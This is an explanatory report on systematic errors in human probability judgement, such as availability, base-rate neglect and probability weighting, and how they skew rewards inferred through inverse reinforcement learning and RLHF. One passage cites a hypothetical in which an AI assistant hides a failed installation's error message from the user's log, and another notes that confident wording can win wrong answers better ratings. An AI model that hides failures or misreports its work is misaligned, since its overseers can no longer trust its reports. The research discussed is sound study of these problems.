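# Errors in human probability judgement and what they do to systems that learn from human feedback and demonstrations

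## How do learning systems use human feedback and demonstrations, and where do probabilities enter?

In learning from human feedback and demonstrations, a machine-learning system acquires its goal from what people do or prefer, instead of from a formula that a programmer wrote in advance. Engineers use these methods for goals that nobody knows how to write down, such as giving helpful answers or driving considerately. But people's actions depend on how likely they think the various results are, as well as on what they want, and people misjudge likelihoods in systematic ways. For example, they may rate an event as probable because instances of it come easily to mind. A system designed on the assumption that people judge probabilities accurately can therefore mistake a false belief for a preference.

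### A decision problem

Researchers usually describe a choice under uncertainty as a Markov decision process. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, defines this process by a set of states (the situations a person can be in), a set of actions, dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor. The dynamics are the probabilities that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each state according to how good it is for the person deciding. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. "Reward" in this technical sense need not involve money or praise.

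Take a courier who stands at a fork with a parcel. The short path runs along a cliff edge and takes 10 minutes; the long path goes through a valley and takes 30. Suppose that every minute of walking costs the courier 1 point and that a slip on the cliff path costs another 200, though the courier still gets up and delivers the parcel. Suppose also that the chance of a slip is 2 per cent. The expected value of an action is the value of each possible outcome, multiplied by its probability and added up:

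EV(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action) × value(outcome)

For the short path this gives 0.98 × (−10) + 0.02 × (−210) = −14, and for the long path −30. The short path is better as long as the chance of a slip is below 10 per cent, where the two paths tie.

In problems with many steps, the same calculation repeats at each step. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the states that may follow, each weighted by its probability, so the value of every action with uncertain consequences depends on probabilities. This recursion is called the Bellman equation.

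### Three uses of human data

The simplest way to use a record of the courier's walks is to copy them. In imitation learning, an engineer fits a function that predicts the action from the state, much as one might predict a label from a photograph. Rawat and Rust point out that this doesn't require assuming the actions were good. Imitation also gives little guidance once circumstances change. If the council puts a handrail along the cliff, the fitted function can't show whether the courier's old habits still make sense, because it doesn't include the reasons for them.

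Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reason behind the recorded actions. The learner searches for a reward function under which those actions are the best or nearly the best, then uses that function to plan afresh. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers estimated a route-preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. *MAVRL* (2026) tests how well inferred rewards carry over to altered conditions, using small simulated grids that contain cliffs or traps, much like the courier's fork. The experimenters inferred the rewards once, held them fixed, and then raised the chance of a random move from 0 to as much as 0.8. At 0.8, the choice of method no longer affected performance. The main attraction of learning a reward function is that it can be reused in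 new conditions, but this also means that an error in it can affect decisions in situations very different from the one that produced it.

People can recognise some behaviour that is too hard for them to demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained systems to produce such behaviour by asking people to compare examples. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video-game player and indicated which clip they preferred. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their answers, while a second network learned to act in ways that the reward model scored highly. The second network's new behaviour supplied more clips to compare, and the cycle repeated. A typical comparison took three to five seconds, and most of the tasks took between half an hour and five hours of human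 time. About an hour of feedback was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip.

This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). With language models, the rater reads two answers instead of watching two clips. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes RLHF as a default part of many language-model pipelines. It also lists strong assumptions behind RLHF, including that raters recognise good performance when they see it.

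### From values to choices

People are not perfectly consistent, so a learner needs a rule that connects how good an option is with how often a person picks it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one rule can cover demonstrations, comparisons and several other kinds of feedback. They treat each as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison the set is explicit, since the rater sees both items. In a demonstration it is implicit, and consists of every path the courier could have walked. The probability of a choice then rises exponentially with its expected value:

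P(choose c) = exp(beta × EV(c)) / sum over all options c′ of exp(beta × EV(c′))

This is the Boltzmann-rational model. With only two options it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, the usual one for preference comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(beta × (value of A − value of B)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The parameter beta measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At beta = 0 the person chooses at random, and as beta goes to infinity the person always chooses the best option (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*). Many studies leave beta out of the formula, which is the same as setting it to 1. The courier, whose two paths differ by 16 points, has a 54 per cent chance of taking the short path when beta is 0.01, an 83 per cent chance when it is 0.1, and is nearly certain to take it when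 beta is 1.

To learn from comparisons, an engineer uses the formula to find the reward function that makes the recorded answers most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, and cautions that using the model does not imply that human values are literally a single number. Only differences in reward affect the predictions, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. Beta and the scale of the rewards also trade off against each other, so multiplying every reward by ten and dividing beta by ten leaves the predicted choices the same. Christiano and colleagues added a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes press the wrong button even when the difference is obvious.

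Both beta and this correction describe random variation in choices, with the higher-value option still the more likely choice. Neither describes a person who consistently misjudges probabilities in one direction.

### Where the probabilities sit

The courier's walk is a choice under risk, so the probability of slipping is multiplied by the 200 points the courier would lose. Ghosal and colleagues refine the model for demonstrations whose outcomes depend partly on chance. A courier can choose the cliff path but cannot guarantee a walk without a slip, so it would be wrong to treat the whole walk as the courier's choice. Ghosal and colleagues therefore apply the Boltzmann formula to each action in turn, using the value the person can expect from that point on.

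Similarly, choosing between plans means comparing forecasts. Someone who prefers one of two holiday itineraries before travelling has predicted how each trip would go. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of the conversation, before the purchase has arrived. It defines the "foresight value" of an interaction as the benefit expected under the person's own prediction of what will follow. Hindsight feedback is collected after the person has seen the result, so it does not depend on that prediction.

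A rater who cannot check two conflicting factual answers has to gamble on the one that seems more likely to be true. If a true answer is worth 1 and a false one 0, the expected value of an answer is the rater's probability that it is true. Such judgements are often hard. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports a finding that people who evaluated machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, and warns that confident wording can earn a wrong answer better feedback. Raters may overlook errors through haste as much as through misjudging probabilities, so this evidence shows that they work under uncertainty but not how they handle it.

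People may also have to judge the probability of something that has already happened. In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), an AI assistant installs software and the user sees only a log. If the log contains no error messages, the assistant might have left the system untouched, or an installation might have failed and the assistant hidden the message. The user must assign probabilities to these possibilities. Lang and colleagues keep the logistic formula but replace the value of what actually happened with the value the user expects given the log.

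People can also state a probability, as when a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. This is the only kind of data that measures belief directly. Interpreting an honest forecast doesn't require knowing whether the forecaster likes rain. A system that learns to reproduce such numbers will also reproduce their errors.

In contrast to all of these cases, people don't need to forecast anything when they compare outcomes they can fully see. For example, a rater might watch one parcel arrive intact after 10 minutes and another after 30, with nothing else depending on the difference. The formula of Christiano and colleagues fits this case because it adds up only the reward within each clip. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) still describes this summed-reward model as the most common one.

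Raters who see a whole clip may still have to judge what would happen after it ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall and the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because only the second shows any damage. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second, which would mean considering what happens after the first clip ends. They raise a related difficulty with lottery tickets. A clip of someone buying a winning ticket contains a large reward, but a rater who wants to judge the decision and not the luck has to consider the odds.

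Their alternative model scores each clip by its regret, which is how far its actions fall short of the best available ones, counting expected future value. It predicted real people's preferences in a grid-world task better than the summed-reward model did. This is decent evidence that raters look ahead, but the task involved no chance, so the result is not evidence of how well they judge probabilities when they do. The two models agree when both clips start from the same state, run until the task ends, and involve no chance. These are roughly the conditions under which raters can compare clips without forecasting.

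### True and believed probability

An expected value can be computed with either of two probabilities. The true probability, p, is the actual chance of an event in the setting where the person chooses. The believed probability, q, is the chance the person assigns to it. For the cliff path, p is 0.02, but a courier who vividly remembers a colleague's fall might put q at 0.2. The courier would then value the short path at −10 − 0.2 × 200 = −50, against −30 for the long one. With beta at 0.1, the Boltzmann formula gives this courier a 12 per cent chance of taking the short path. Using p instead, with the same penalties for walking and slipping, gives 83 per cent. The true probability also depends on the setting. On an icy morning it might well be 0.2, and the courier's estimate would be right.

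Learners usually use p, the real probability, in place of the person's belief. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, observe that most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms assume the person's internal model of the dynamics matches the real dynamics. Economists call the corresponding assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as strong. It is convenient because, if beliefs match reality, a researcher can estimate the probabilities from records of what happened, treat them as known, and attribute whatever remains in the behaviour to preference. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) drops the assumption and lists three things to determine: the reward function, the agent's belief about the dynamics, and the real dynamics.

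In RLHF the assumption is harder to spot, since the reward model may contain no explicit probability. The model learns to predict the raters' answers, including the effects of any forecasts behind them. An engineer makes the assumption by treating the resulting score as an output's actual worth rather than the worth raters expected it to have. Imitation learning does not need the assumption, because it makes no claim about what the person wanted, but q still influences the actions it copies.

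The claim that a learner has no access to a person's "true beliefs" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that the learner doesn't know what the person believed (q), or that it doesn't know which belief would have been correct (p). Reddy and colleagues work on the first problem. They take the real dynamics as known, or as something to learn separately, and estimate the person's internal model of them from behaviour. A learner with an accident register for the cliff path would be in the same position, because it could estimate p well but wouldn't know what the courier believed. If the path had opened yesterday, the courier might be able to tell the learner q, but nobody would have the records needed to estimate p.

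## Which errors in human probability judgement are systematic, and what causes them?

The courier who put the chance of a slip at 20 per cent, when it was 2, vividly remembered a colleague's fall. If such mistakes were random, some couriers would guess too high and others too low, and the errors would cancel out over a large group. A systematic error leans the same way across people or occasions, so collecting more judgements doesn't remove it. Psychologists have described several such errors since the early 1970s. They agree fairly well on what the errors are, but much less on what causes them. The causes matter because they determine whether anyone could predict an error in a new setting and correct for it.

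### Availability

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how frequent or likely something is by how easily instances come to mind. This usually works, since common things are easier to recall than rare ones. But fame, vividness and the way memory is organised also affect ease of recall, and none of these has to correlate with frequency.

Researchers first checked that people can sense how easily examples come to mind. Participants had seven seconds to estimate how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average estimates correlated at 0.93 with the numbers people actually named.

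The best-known test relies on people finding it easier to think of words by their first letter than by their third. The researchers asked 152 people whether each of K, L, N, R and V appears more often in first or third position in English words of at least three letters. All five are more common in third position, but 105 people chose first position for most of the letters. The median estimate for every letter was that it appears first twice as often as third. K actually appears third about twice as often as first. Paying people for accuracy in a variant of the task made no difference.

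In another study, participants heard a list of 39 names, one every two seconds. Nineteen belonged to very famous people of one sex and 20 to less famous people of the other. One group wrote down the names they remembered, and on average recalled 12.3 of the 19 more famous names and 8.4 of the other 20. A separate group judged whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of 99 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. This is stronger evidence than the letter study because the researchers controlled what people heard and measured recall directly.

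The famous-names experiment doesn't show whether people relied on how many names they recalled or on how easy recall felt, because fame increases both. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) separated the two by asking people to recall either 4 or 12 childhood events. Those who recalled 12 were more likely to conclude that they couldn't remember large parts of their childhood, apparently because the task felt hard. The effect weakened when the experimenters led people to blame the difficulty on the task. This shows that the feeling of ease can outweigh the amount recalled, although people were judging their memory rather than a probability.

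### Judged causes of death

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) compared people's judgements of real risks with American mortality statistics for 41 causes of death. The researchers asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters which cause in each of 106 pairs was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and by what ratio. Strokes killed 85 per cent more people than all accidents combined, but only 20 per cent of the students chose stroke. On average, the students judged accidents to be 25 times as common a cause of death as strokes.

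Other students estimated yearly deaths directly. As a starting point, the researchers correctly told one group that motor vehicle accidents caused 50,000 deaths a year, and the other that electrocution caused 1,000. Both groups overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, which Lichtenstein and colleagues called the primary bias. The motor vehicle group estimated 379 deaths from botulism, when the true figure was 2, and 25,900 from heart disease, when it was 738,000.

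A secondary bias made estimates differ between causes of death that were about equally common. Tornadoes killed about 90 people a year and lightning 107, but the same group estimated 688 and 128. These deviations correlated at 0.91 between the two groups and partly matched newspaper coverage. In 184 days of a local paper, homicide deaths appeared 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicide was more common.

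People can exaggerate a vivid cause of death relative to other causes while still underestimating it in absolute terms. In the study, the group that started from motor vehicle accidents put homicide at 8,441 deaths, roughly twice what the overall curve predicted for a cause that common, but less than half the true figure of 18,860. The common summary of the study, that dramatic causes of death are overestimated, leaves out this distinction. Participants did no better when they were told about the suspected sources of bias and asked to avoid them.

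### Does availability explain these results?

By 1998 the letter study was in almost every cognitive psychology textbook, but Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, could find only one published replication, a one-page article. They also discussed Lopes and Oden's objection that the original study used only consonants that are more common in third position, although 12 of the 20 English consonants are more common in first. Someone who knew only this general pattern would have made the same mistake without relying on ease of recall.

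Sedlmeier and colleagues turned availability into two measurable hypotheses. People might base their estimate on how many words they can produce for each position in a short time, or on how quickly they can produce one. Separate groups of German speakers supplied both measurements, which came out at or above 50 per cent in favour of the first position for every letter. The rival hypothesis was that people register the frequencies of individual letters quite accurately but give estimates that are too close to the middle:

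estimate = actual − 0.7 × (actual − 50%)

The letter R shows how the predictions differ. Among German words with R in first or second position, it comes first about 20 per cent of the time. The shrinkage rule predicts that people will estimate about 41 per cent, and availability predicts about 60 per cent. Across three studies with 581 participants in total, people's estimates generally followed the actual order of the letters and fitted the shrinkage rule best.

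This seriously challenges the letter study as evidence for availability, but it doesn't fully explain the 1973 result. Shrinkage can move an estimate towards 50 per cent but not past it, and the original participants gave first position a share of about 67 per cent for letters that were actually rarer there. The language and the positions also differed between the studies. Either Lopes and Oden's explanation or availability could account for what shrinkage leaves unexplained.

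For risks the contest was closer. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, tested four possible mechanisms on the 1978 causes of death, on cancers and on infectious diseases, using German statistics. In the recall version of availability, people count cases among their family, friends and acquaintances. The predicted share of people who choose risk A as more common than risk B is

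recalled cases of A / (recalled cases of A + recalled cases of B)

The fluency version used the number of times the German press mentioned each risk instead of recalled cases. In one of the other two mechanisms, people know the true frequencies, but their estimates are pulled toward the average. In the other, they guess from the average of a broad category such as diseases or accidents.

Recall of cases from people's own circles and shrunken true frequencies were the best predictors of 110 students' choices, and they did almost equally well. This is partly because the people someone knows are a decent sample. Across the 1978 list, the number of cases people could recall correlated at 0.77 with actual mortality. Press mentions predicted the choices less well, except for cancers, which is weak evidence against the idea that people get their errors from the news.

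*The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) revisits the 1978 conclusion and sums up its answer as "biased media, but unbiased minds". Newspapers over-report dramatic deaths, but in later replications people did not reliably overestimate them. The claim that people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones is therefore better supported than the claim that media coverage distorts particular judgements. The cause also matters for correcting the errors, because shrinkage would affect everyone in a similar way, while recall from one's own circle would give each person a different error.

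### Base rates and conjunctions

People also go wrong when they combine probabilities. Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common something is when judging a particular case. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 has a disease, and that a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. Bayes' rule gives the chance that someone with a positive result is ill:

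P(ill | positive) = P(positive | ill) × P(ill) / P(positive)
= (1 × 0.001) / (1 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999)
≈ 0.02

Suppose that in a group of 1,000 people, a test for a disease comes back positive for the one person who is ill and for about 50 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive then has about a 2 per cent chance of being ill. Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys put this problem to 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard in 1978. Only 11 answered 2 per cent, and 27 answered 95 per cent. When Manrai and colleagues repeated the question in Boston in 2014, 14 of 61 people answered correctly, and 95 per cent was again the most common answer.

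Researchers can treat base-rate neglect as a matter of degree by making a small change to Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the prior odds of illness, here 1 to 999, by the strength of the evidence, here 20. The modified version first raises the prior odds to a power a. The correct answer comes from a = 1, while a = 0 ignores the base rate and reproduces the mistaken answer of 20 to 1, or 95 per cent. An intermediate value of a = 0.5 gives 39 per cent.

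The same confusion may have affected judgements about causes of death. Lichtenstein and colleagues asked students to compare smallpox, which had killed nobody in the United States since 1949, with smallpox vaccination, which killed a few people a year. Only 26 per cent of the students chose vaccination as the more likely cause of death. The researchers suggested that people were judging how deadly each condition is for someone who has it, and overlooking how many Americans were vaccinated and how few had smallpox.

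Tversky and Kahneman attribute many such errors to representativeness, or judging probability by resemblance. Their most famous example, from 1983, describes Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had been concerned with discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85 per cent chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judging "A and B" to be more probable than A alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

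Availability can produce a similar error without a personality sketch. *The Availability Heuristic*, a teaching page from the University of New South Wales, describes asking people how many words in a passage end in "ing" or in "g". People tend to give the larger number for "ing", although every word ending in "ing" also ends in "g".

Critics of the Linda study argued that the wording misled people. A participant might take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, or understand "probable" as "plausible given the description". Gigerenzer argued that the error largely disappears with frequency wording, which asks how many of 100 people fit each description. Some of the evidence came from Tversky and Kahneman, who found that frequency wording cut the error rate from 65 to 25 per cent in a question about heart attacks. Hertwig and Kahneman, who disagreed about the cause, later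 ran joint experiments with Mellers as arbiter and found that frequency wording did not reliably eliminate the error. Frequency wording also helps with base rates. Cosmides and Tooby (1996) found that it raised the share of correct answers to the medical problem from 12 to 76 per cent.

Asking for frequencies may change the source of error more than it removes error. Jones, Taylor Jones and Frisch (1995), in *Biases of Probability Assessment*, argue that frequency questions correspond to availability and single-case questions to representativeness. On that view, someone who counts bank tellers stops comparing Linda with a stereotype and instead relies on the examples that come to mind.

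### Overconfidence

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days for which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. In many studies people are overconfident, meaning that the answers they rate as 90 per cent certain are right less than 90 per cent of the time. The problem is clearest when people give ranges. Alpert and Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98 per cent sure contained an unknown quantity, and the true value fell outside about 40 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent.

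Overconfidence is strongest on hard questions and often turns into underconfidence on easy ones. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu showed in 1994 that part of overconfidence may be random error in how people translate a feeling of certainty into a number. When someone says 95 per cent, random error is more likely to have pushed the answer up than down.

Overconfidence is different from incoherence. Someone who gives rain a 90 per cent chance and no rain 10 per cent is coherent, because the numbers obey the rules of probability, but may still be badly calibrated. The conjunction fallacy breaks those rules, so an observer can detect it without knowing Linda's actual job.

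### False beliefs and probability weighting

All of the errors so far affect q, the believed probability. People can also know a probability exactly and still give the outcome more or less influence on their choice than the probability warrants. Someone who buys a ticket with a printed 1 per cent chance of winning may correctly report that figure and still act as if the chance were larger. This is probability weighting, and Prelec proposed a widely used formula for it in 1998:

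w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^gamma)

Here w(p) is the weight of a stated probability p in the decision. When gamma is 1, the weight equals the probability. When gamma is below 1, probabilities below about 0.37 get too much weight and those above it get too little. With gamma at 0.65, a 1 per cent chance gets a weight of about 0.067, a 50 per cent chance 0.45, and a 99 per cent chance 0.95.

Suppose the courier has read the accident register and knows that the chance of a slip is 2 per cent. With gamma at 0.65, that chance gets a weight of about 0.088, which lowers the value of the short path from −14 to about −28, close to the long path's −30. With beta at 0.1, the chance of taking the short path falls from 83 to 56 per cent, even though the courier's belief is correct. If the belief were also wrong, the courier would in effect use w(q), which combines the two distortions. Some methods for learning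 rewards include a weighting function for this reason.

Choices consistent with probability weighting replicate well. In 2020, Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the gambles from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on choice under risk with 4,098 people in 19 countries. They reproduced the pattern of results for 94 per cent of the items, though some effects were smaller.

Prelec's function describes the pattern without explaining it. In *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025) propose that the brain stores a probability as a noisy signal, then makes the best estimate it can by combining that signal with a prior, an expectation about which probabilities are common. They prove that the average error in this model has three parts: estimates move inward from the ends of the scale, away from values the brain encodes precisely, and towards values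 that are likely under the prior. Under this model, the usual weighting curve implies that people encode probabilities most precisely near 0 and 1.

The prediction was tested on data from 86 people who had judged what percentage of the dots in a display were a given colour. The model that fit best let the data determine both the encoding and the prior, and its encoding was highly precise at both ends of the percentage scale, as predicted. The same pattern appeared in data on pricing lotteries and choosing between gambles.

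These results blur the distinction between false beliefs about probabilities and misweighting of known probabilities, because one process may well cause both. People doing the dot task are not told the percentage, so a wrong answer is a false belief. People offered lottery tickets are told the probabilities, so their error is in the weight they give them. The distinction is still useful in practice, because someone who overweights a printed 1 per cent will report 1 per cent when asked, while someone with a false belief will report the false number.

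### Description and experience

People seldom learn everyday risks from a printed number. In 2004 Hertwig, Barron and colleagues had some people read descriptions of gambles and others learn about them by sampling outcomes on a computer. One problem offered a choice between a sure 3 and an 80 per cent chance of 4. The gamble was chosen by 36 per cent of those who read the probabilities and 88 per cent of those who sampled. People seemed to give too much weight to the rare bad outcome, getting nothing, when they read about it, and too little when they learned from experience. Researchers call this the description–experience gap.

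Small samples explain much of why people underestimate rare events when they learn from experience. In experiments where participants sampled outcomes from two options before choosing, they typically drew only about 15 in total. To see the effect of a small sample, suppose couriers have a 2 per cent chance of slipping on each walk. After 20 walks, about 67 per cent of them (0.98^20) would have no slip to remember, while a courier who had slipped once would have seen a rate of 5 per cent. Most couriers would therefore be too optimistic, even though the average rate across all of them would still be 2 per cent.

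A courier who has never seen a slip may therefore hold a false belief, even after reasoning correctly from a misleading sample. People can overweight a described risk without holding a false belief. Researchers still dispute how much of the gap remains after correcting for unrepresentative samples. People may also give extra weight to their most recent experiences.

The participants who overestimated rare causes of death in the 1978 study were judging causes that the researchers had named, which may explain why that finding seems to conflict with this one. Being asked about botulism brings it to mind, but a courier at the fork may not think of slipping at all.

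### Sampling and noise

Several theories try to explain these errors with one process instead of a separate shortcut for each. The simplest is the noise model that Costello and Watts published in 2014 in *Surprisingly Rational*. In their account, people estimate a probability by counting remembered instances, but misread each one with probability d. An instance of the event counts correctly with probability 1 − d, and a non-instance counts by mistake with probability d. If P is the event's actual share of the memories, then

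mean estimate = P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = (1 − 2d)P + d

When d is 0.1, the average estimate is 11.6 per cent for a 2 per cent event and 82 per cent for a 90 per cent event. This reproduces the tendency to overestimate rare events and underestimate common ones, without assuming any effect of vividness or the media.

More surprisingly, the model also predicts that noise cancels out in some combinations of estimates. For any events A and B, such as cold and rain, probability theory requires that P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0. Noise adds d to each of the four estimates on average, and because two are added and two subtracted, the d's cancel. Costello and Watts found that this combination of people's estimates did average close to zero. On combinations where the noise doesn't cancel, the same people departed from probability theory in the predicted direction. It is hard to see why shortcuts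 unrelated to probability theory would produce this result.

The conjunction fallacy is harder to explain with the model. If the same amount of noise affects every judgement, people will sometimes rate "A and B" as more probable than A by accident, but no more than half the time. In the Linda study, 85 per cent did so. Costello and Watts later answered that conjunctions are more complicated to evaluate, so judgements of them are noisier. This fits the data but adds another free parameter.

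In the Bayesian sampler, which Zhu, Sanborn and Chater published in 2020, memory works without misreading. People imagine a small number of cases, N, and count how many contain the event, S. Because a few cases are weak evidence, they adjust the answer towards the middle:

estimate = (S + b) / (N + 2b)

The constant b represents how strongly people expect moderate probabilities. If b is 1, someone who imagines eight cases without a slip will answer 10 per cent rather than zero. Averaged over many judgements, these estimates follow the same straight line as in the noise model, with d = b / (N + 2b), which is 0.1 in this example. Because the two theories predict the same average estimates for single events, researchers have to compare them on other data, such as how much answers vary and how people judge conditional probabilities.

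Neither theory explains why the colleague's fall comes to mind so readily. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Overrepresentation of Extreme Events in Decision Making*, argue that people who can imagine only a few outcomes should concentrate on those that matter most for the decision. In their model, the chance of imagining an outcome is proportional to

P(outcome) × |value of outcome − average value|

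Suppose a walk along the cliff path has a 2 per cent chance of a scrape, for a total score of −20, and a 2 per cent chance of a fall, for a total of −210. All other walks score −10. The fall would then make up about 49 per cent of the outcomes the courier imagines and the scrape about 1.4 per cent, although the two are equally likely. A careful decision-maker could correct for this when adding up the values, but the correction is incomplete when they imagine only a few outcomes. Availability bias would then be a side effect of using limited thinking time well.

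### Which of these errors could be undone?

Someone who knew d could invert the noise model's linear equation to recover P from a person's average estimate, though P describes the person's memories and may differ from the true probability. The Bayesian sampler can be inverted in the same way if N and b stay fixed, and so can Prelec's function if gamma does. These theories describe distortions that preserve how events rank by probability, at least on average. However, the evidence that the constants hold from one situation to another is not encouraging.

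Sedlmeier and colleagues took their 70 per cent shrinkage from an older study of letter frequencies. Hertwig and colleagues applied the same calculation to students' estimates of deaths from diseases and got 10 per cent, so a correction tuned to letters would be badly wrong for diseases. Even within one topic, estimates in the 1978 study depended on the starting figure. Students who began from motor vehicle accidents overestimated causes with fewer than about 800 deaths a year, while those who began from electrocution overestimated causes with fewer than about 250. In the Bayesian sampler, anything that changes how many cases people imagine, such as time pressure, would change d.

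Availability errors are harder to reverse because they don't depend on probability alone. If tornadoes and lightning kill about the same number of people but people's estimates for them are very different, no formula that takes only the estimate can recover both true figures. An observer would also need to know what each person has seen and remembers. In the model of Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, an observer would need to know how bad each outcome is for the person, which is what a system that learns rewards is meant to infer.

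How a problem is presented can also change which process people use. Tversky and Kahneman showed 73 people a grid of six rows, each with five Xs and one O, and asked about paths that pass through one symbol per row. Fifty-four thought that paths of six Xs outnumbered paths with five Xs and one O, when the reverse is true. They then described the same problem to 82 people as dealing cards to six players from a deck that was five-sixths X, and 71 correctly judged five Xs and one O to be more likely than six Xs. Because the probabilities were identical in both versions, no single correction could fit both sets of answers.

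Tong and colleagues describe how an error could be partly stable. In a new experiment, they showed people dot displays whose percentages clustered around two values instead of one. The prior the researchers inferred from the answers shifted to match the two clusters, while the encoding remained highly precise near 0 and 1. If this holds outside the laboratory, an observer could measure the encoding once but would have to re-estimate the prior whenever people moved to a setting with different probabilities.

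## How does a misjudged probability become a wrong inferred goal?

People who overestimate the chance of a harm will pay more to prevent it than the real chance warrants. If a learning system uses the real chance, and is built on the assumption that people know it too, it can account for the extra payment only by overestimating how bad the harm would be for them.

### The basic distortion

Suppose a harm would be as bad for someone as losing a sum of money, L, and that they believe its probability is q. They expect to lose q × L on average, so complete protection is worth up to q × L to them. A learner that observes this payment, but assumes they used the true probability p, solves

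p × inferred harm = q × L

and gets

inferred harm = (q / p) × L

Someone who overestimates a risk fivefold looks to the learner like someone who minds the harm five times as much. If someone never thinks of a harm, their estimated probability q is zero and they pay nothing to avoid it, so the learner infers that they don't mind it at all.

Suppose a burglary and a burst pipe would be equally bad for a householder. Burglars recently broke into a neighbour's house, so burglary comes to mind more easily than a burst pipe.

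| | Burglary | Burst pipe |
|---|---|---|
| True harm, L | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| True probability, p | 1% | 1% |
| Believed probability, q | 5% | 0.5% |
| Most the householder will pay, qL | £50 | £5 |
| Harm the learner infers, (q/p)L | £5,000 | £500 |

Now suppose the learner is an assistant that buys things for the householder. It can buy a £30 lock that rules out burglary. It values the lock at 0.01 × £5,000 = £50 and buys it, although the true benefit is £10. It can also buy pipe insulation for £8. The true benefit is again £10, but the assistant values the insulation at 0.01 × £500 = £5 and doesn't buy it.

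The householder would have made the same two decisions. The assistant divides by p when it infers the harm and multiplies by p when it values the protection, so it arrives at the householder's figure, qL. As long as nothing changes, the assistant does no worse than the householder.

The inferred harms can lead to bad advice when the assistant uses them for a different decision. Suppose the householder is moving, and reliable records suggest that one house will have one burglary over the next ten years and the other will have three burst pipes. The true costs are £1,000 for the first house and £3,000 for the second. A householder who had read the records would choose the first house, but the assistant calculates costs of £5,000 and £1,500 and recommends the second.

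Correcting the householder's belief doesn't correct the assistant's inference either. If the householder looks up the crime figures and will now pay only £10 for a lock, an assistant that still assumes the householder's beliefs are accurate must infer that burglary has become less bad for them, treating new information as a change of values.

Probability weighting produces the same distortion without a false belief. If someone gave a known 1 per cent chance a weight of 6.7 per cent, as in the earlier example, the learner would infer a harm of £6,700 instead of £1,000.

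Part of the householder's £50 may be payment for peace of mind rather than a mistake, because fear of burglary is unpleasant and a lock that relieves it is worth more than the burglaries it prevents. The assistant would still be wrong to assign the whole sum to the burglary itself.

### Why more data doesn't remove the error

Real choices are noisy, so the learner has to estimate qL from many decisions. If the householder chooses between buying the lock at price c and going without, the comparison formula becomes

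P(buys) = logistic(beta × (q × L − c))

If beta is 0.1 per pound and the lock is priced at £30, someone with an accurate belief would buy it 12 per cent of the time, and someone who believes the risk is 5 per cent would buy it 88 per cent of the time. At a price of exactly qL, each person is equally likely to buy or refuse, however noisy their choices are. The learner can therefore find a person's qL by finding the price at which that person buys half the time.

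First suppose that people's errors are random. Half of a large group believe the chance of burglary is 0.5 per cent and half believe it is 1.5 per cent. At £10, 38 per cent of the first half and 62 per cent of the second buy the lock, or 50 per cent overall. The halfway price is still £10, so the learner correctly infers a harm of £1,000. The disagreement only makes purchases fall more gradually as the price rises, much as a lower beta would.

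If everyone believes 5 per cent, the halfway price moves to £50. More data then makes the wrong estimate more precise. For a learner that knows beta, 100 offers at £30 would typically give an inferred harm of £5,000, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about £600 either side. With 10,000 offers, the interval shrinks to about £60 either side. The true figure of £1,000 is far outside both intervals. The learner can't detect the error from the fit, because a harm of £5,000 at a probability of 1 per cent predicts exactly the same purchases at every price as a harm of £1,000 at 5 per cent.

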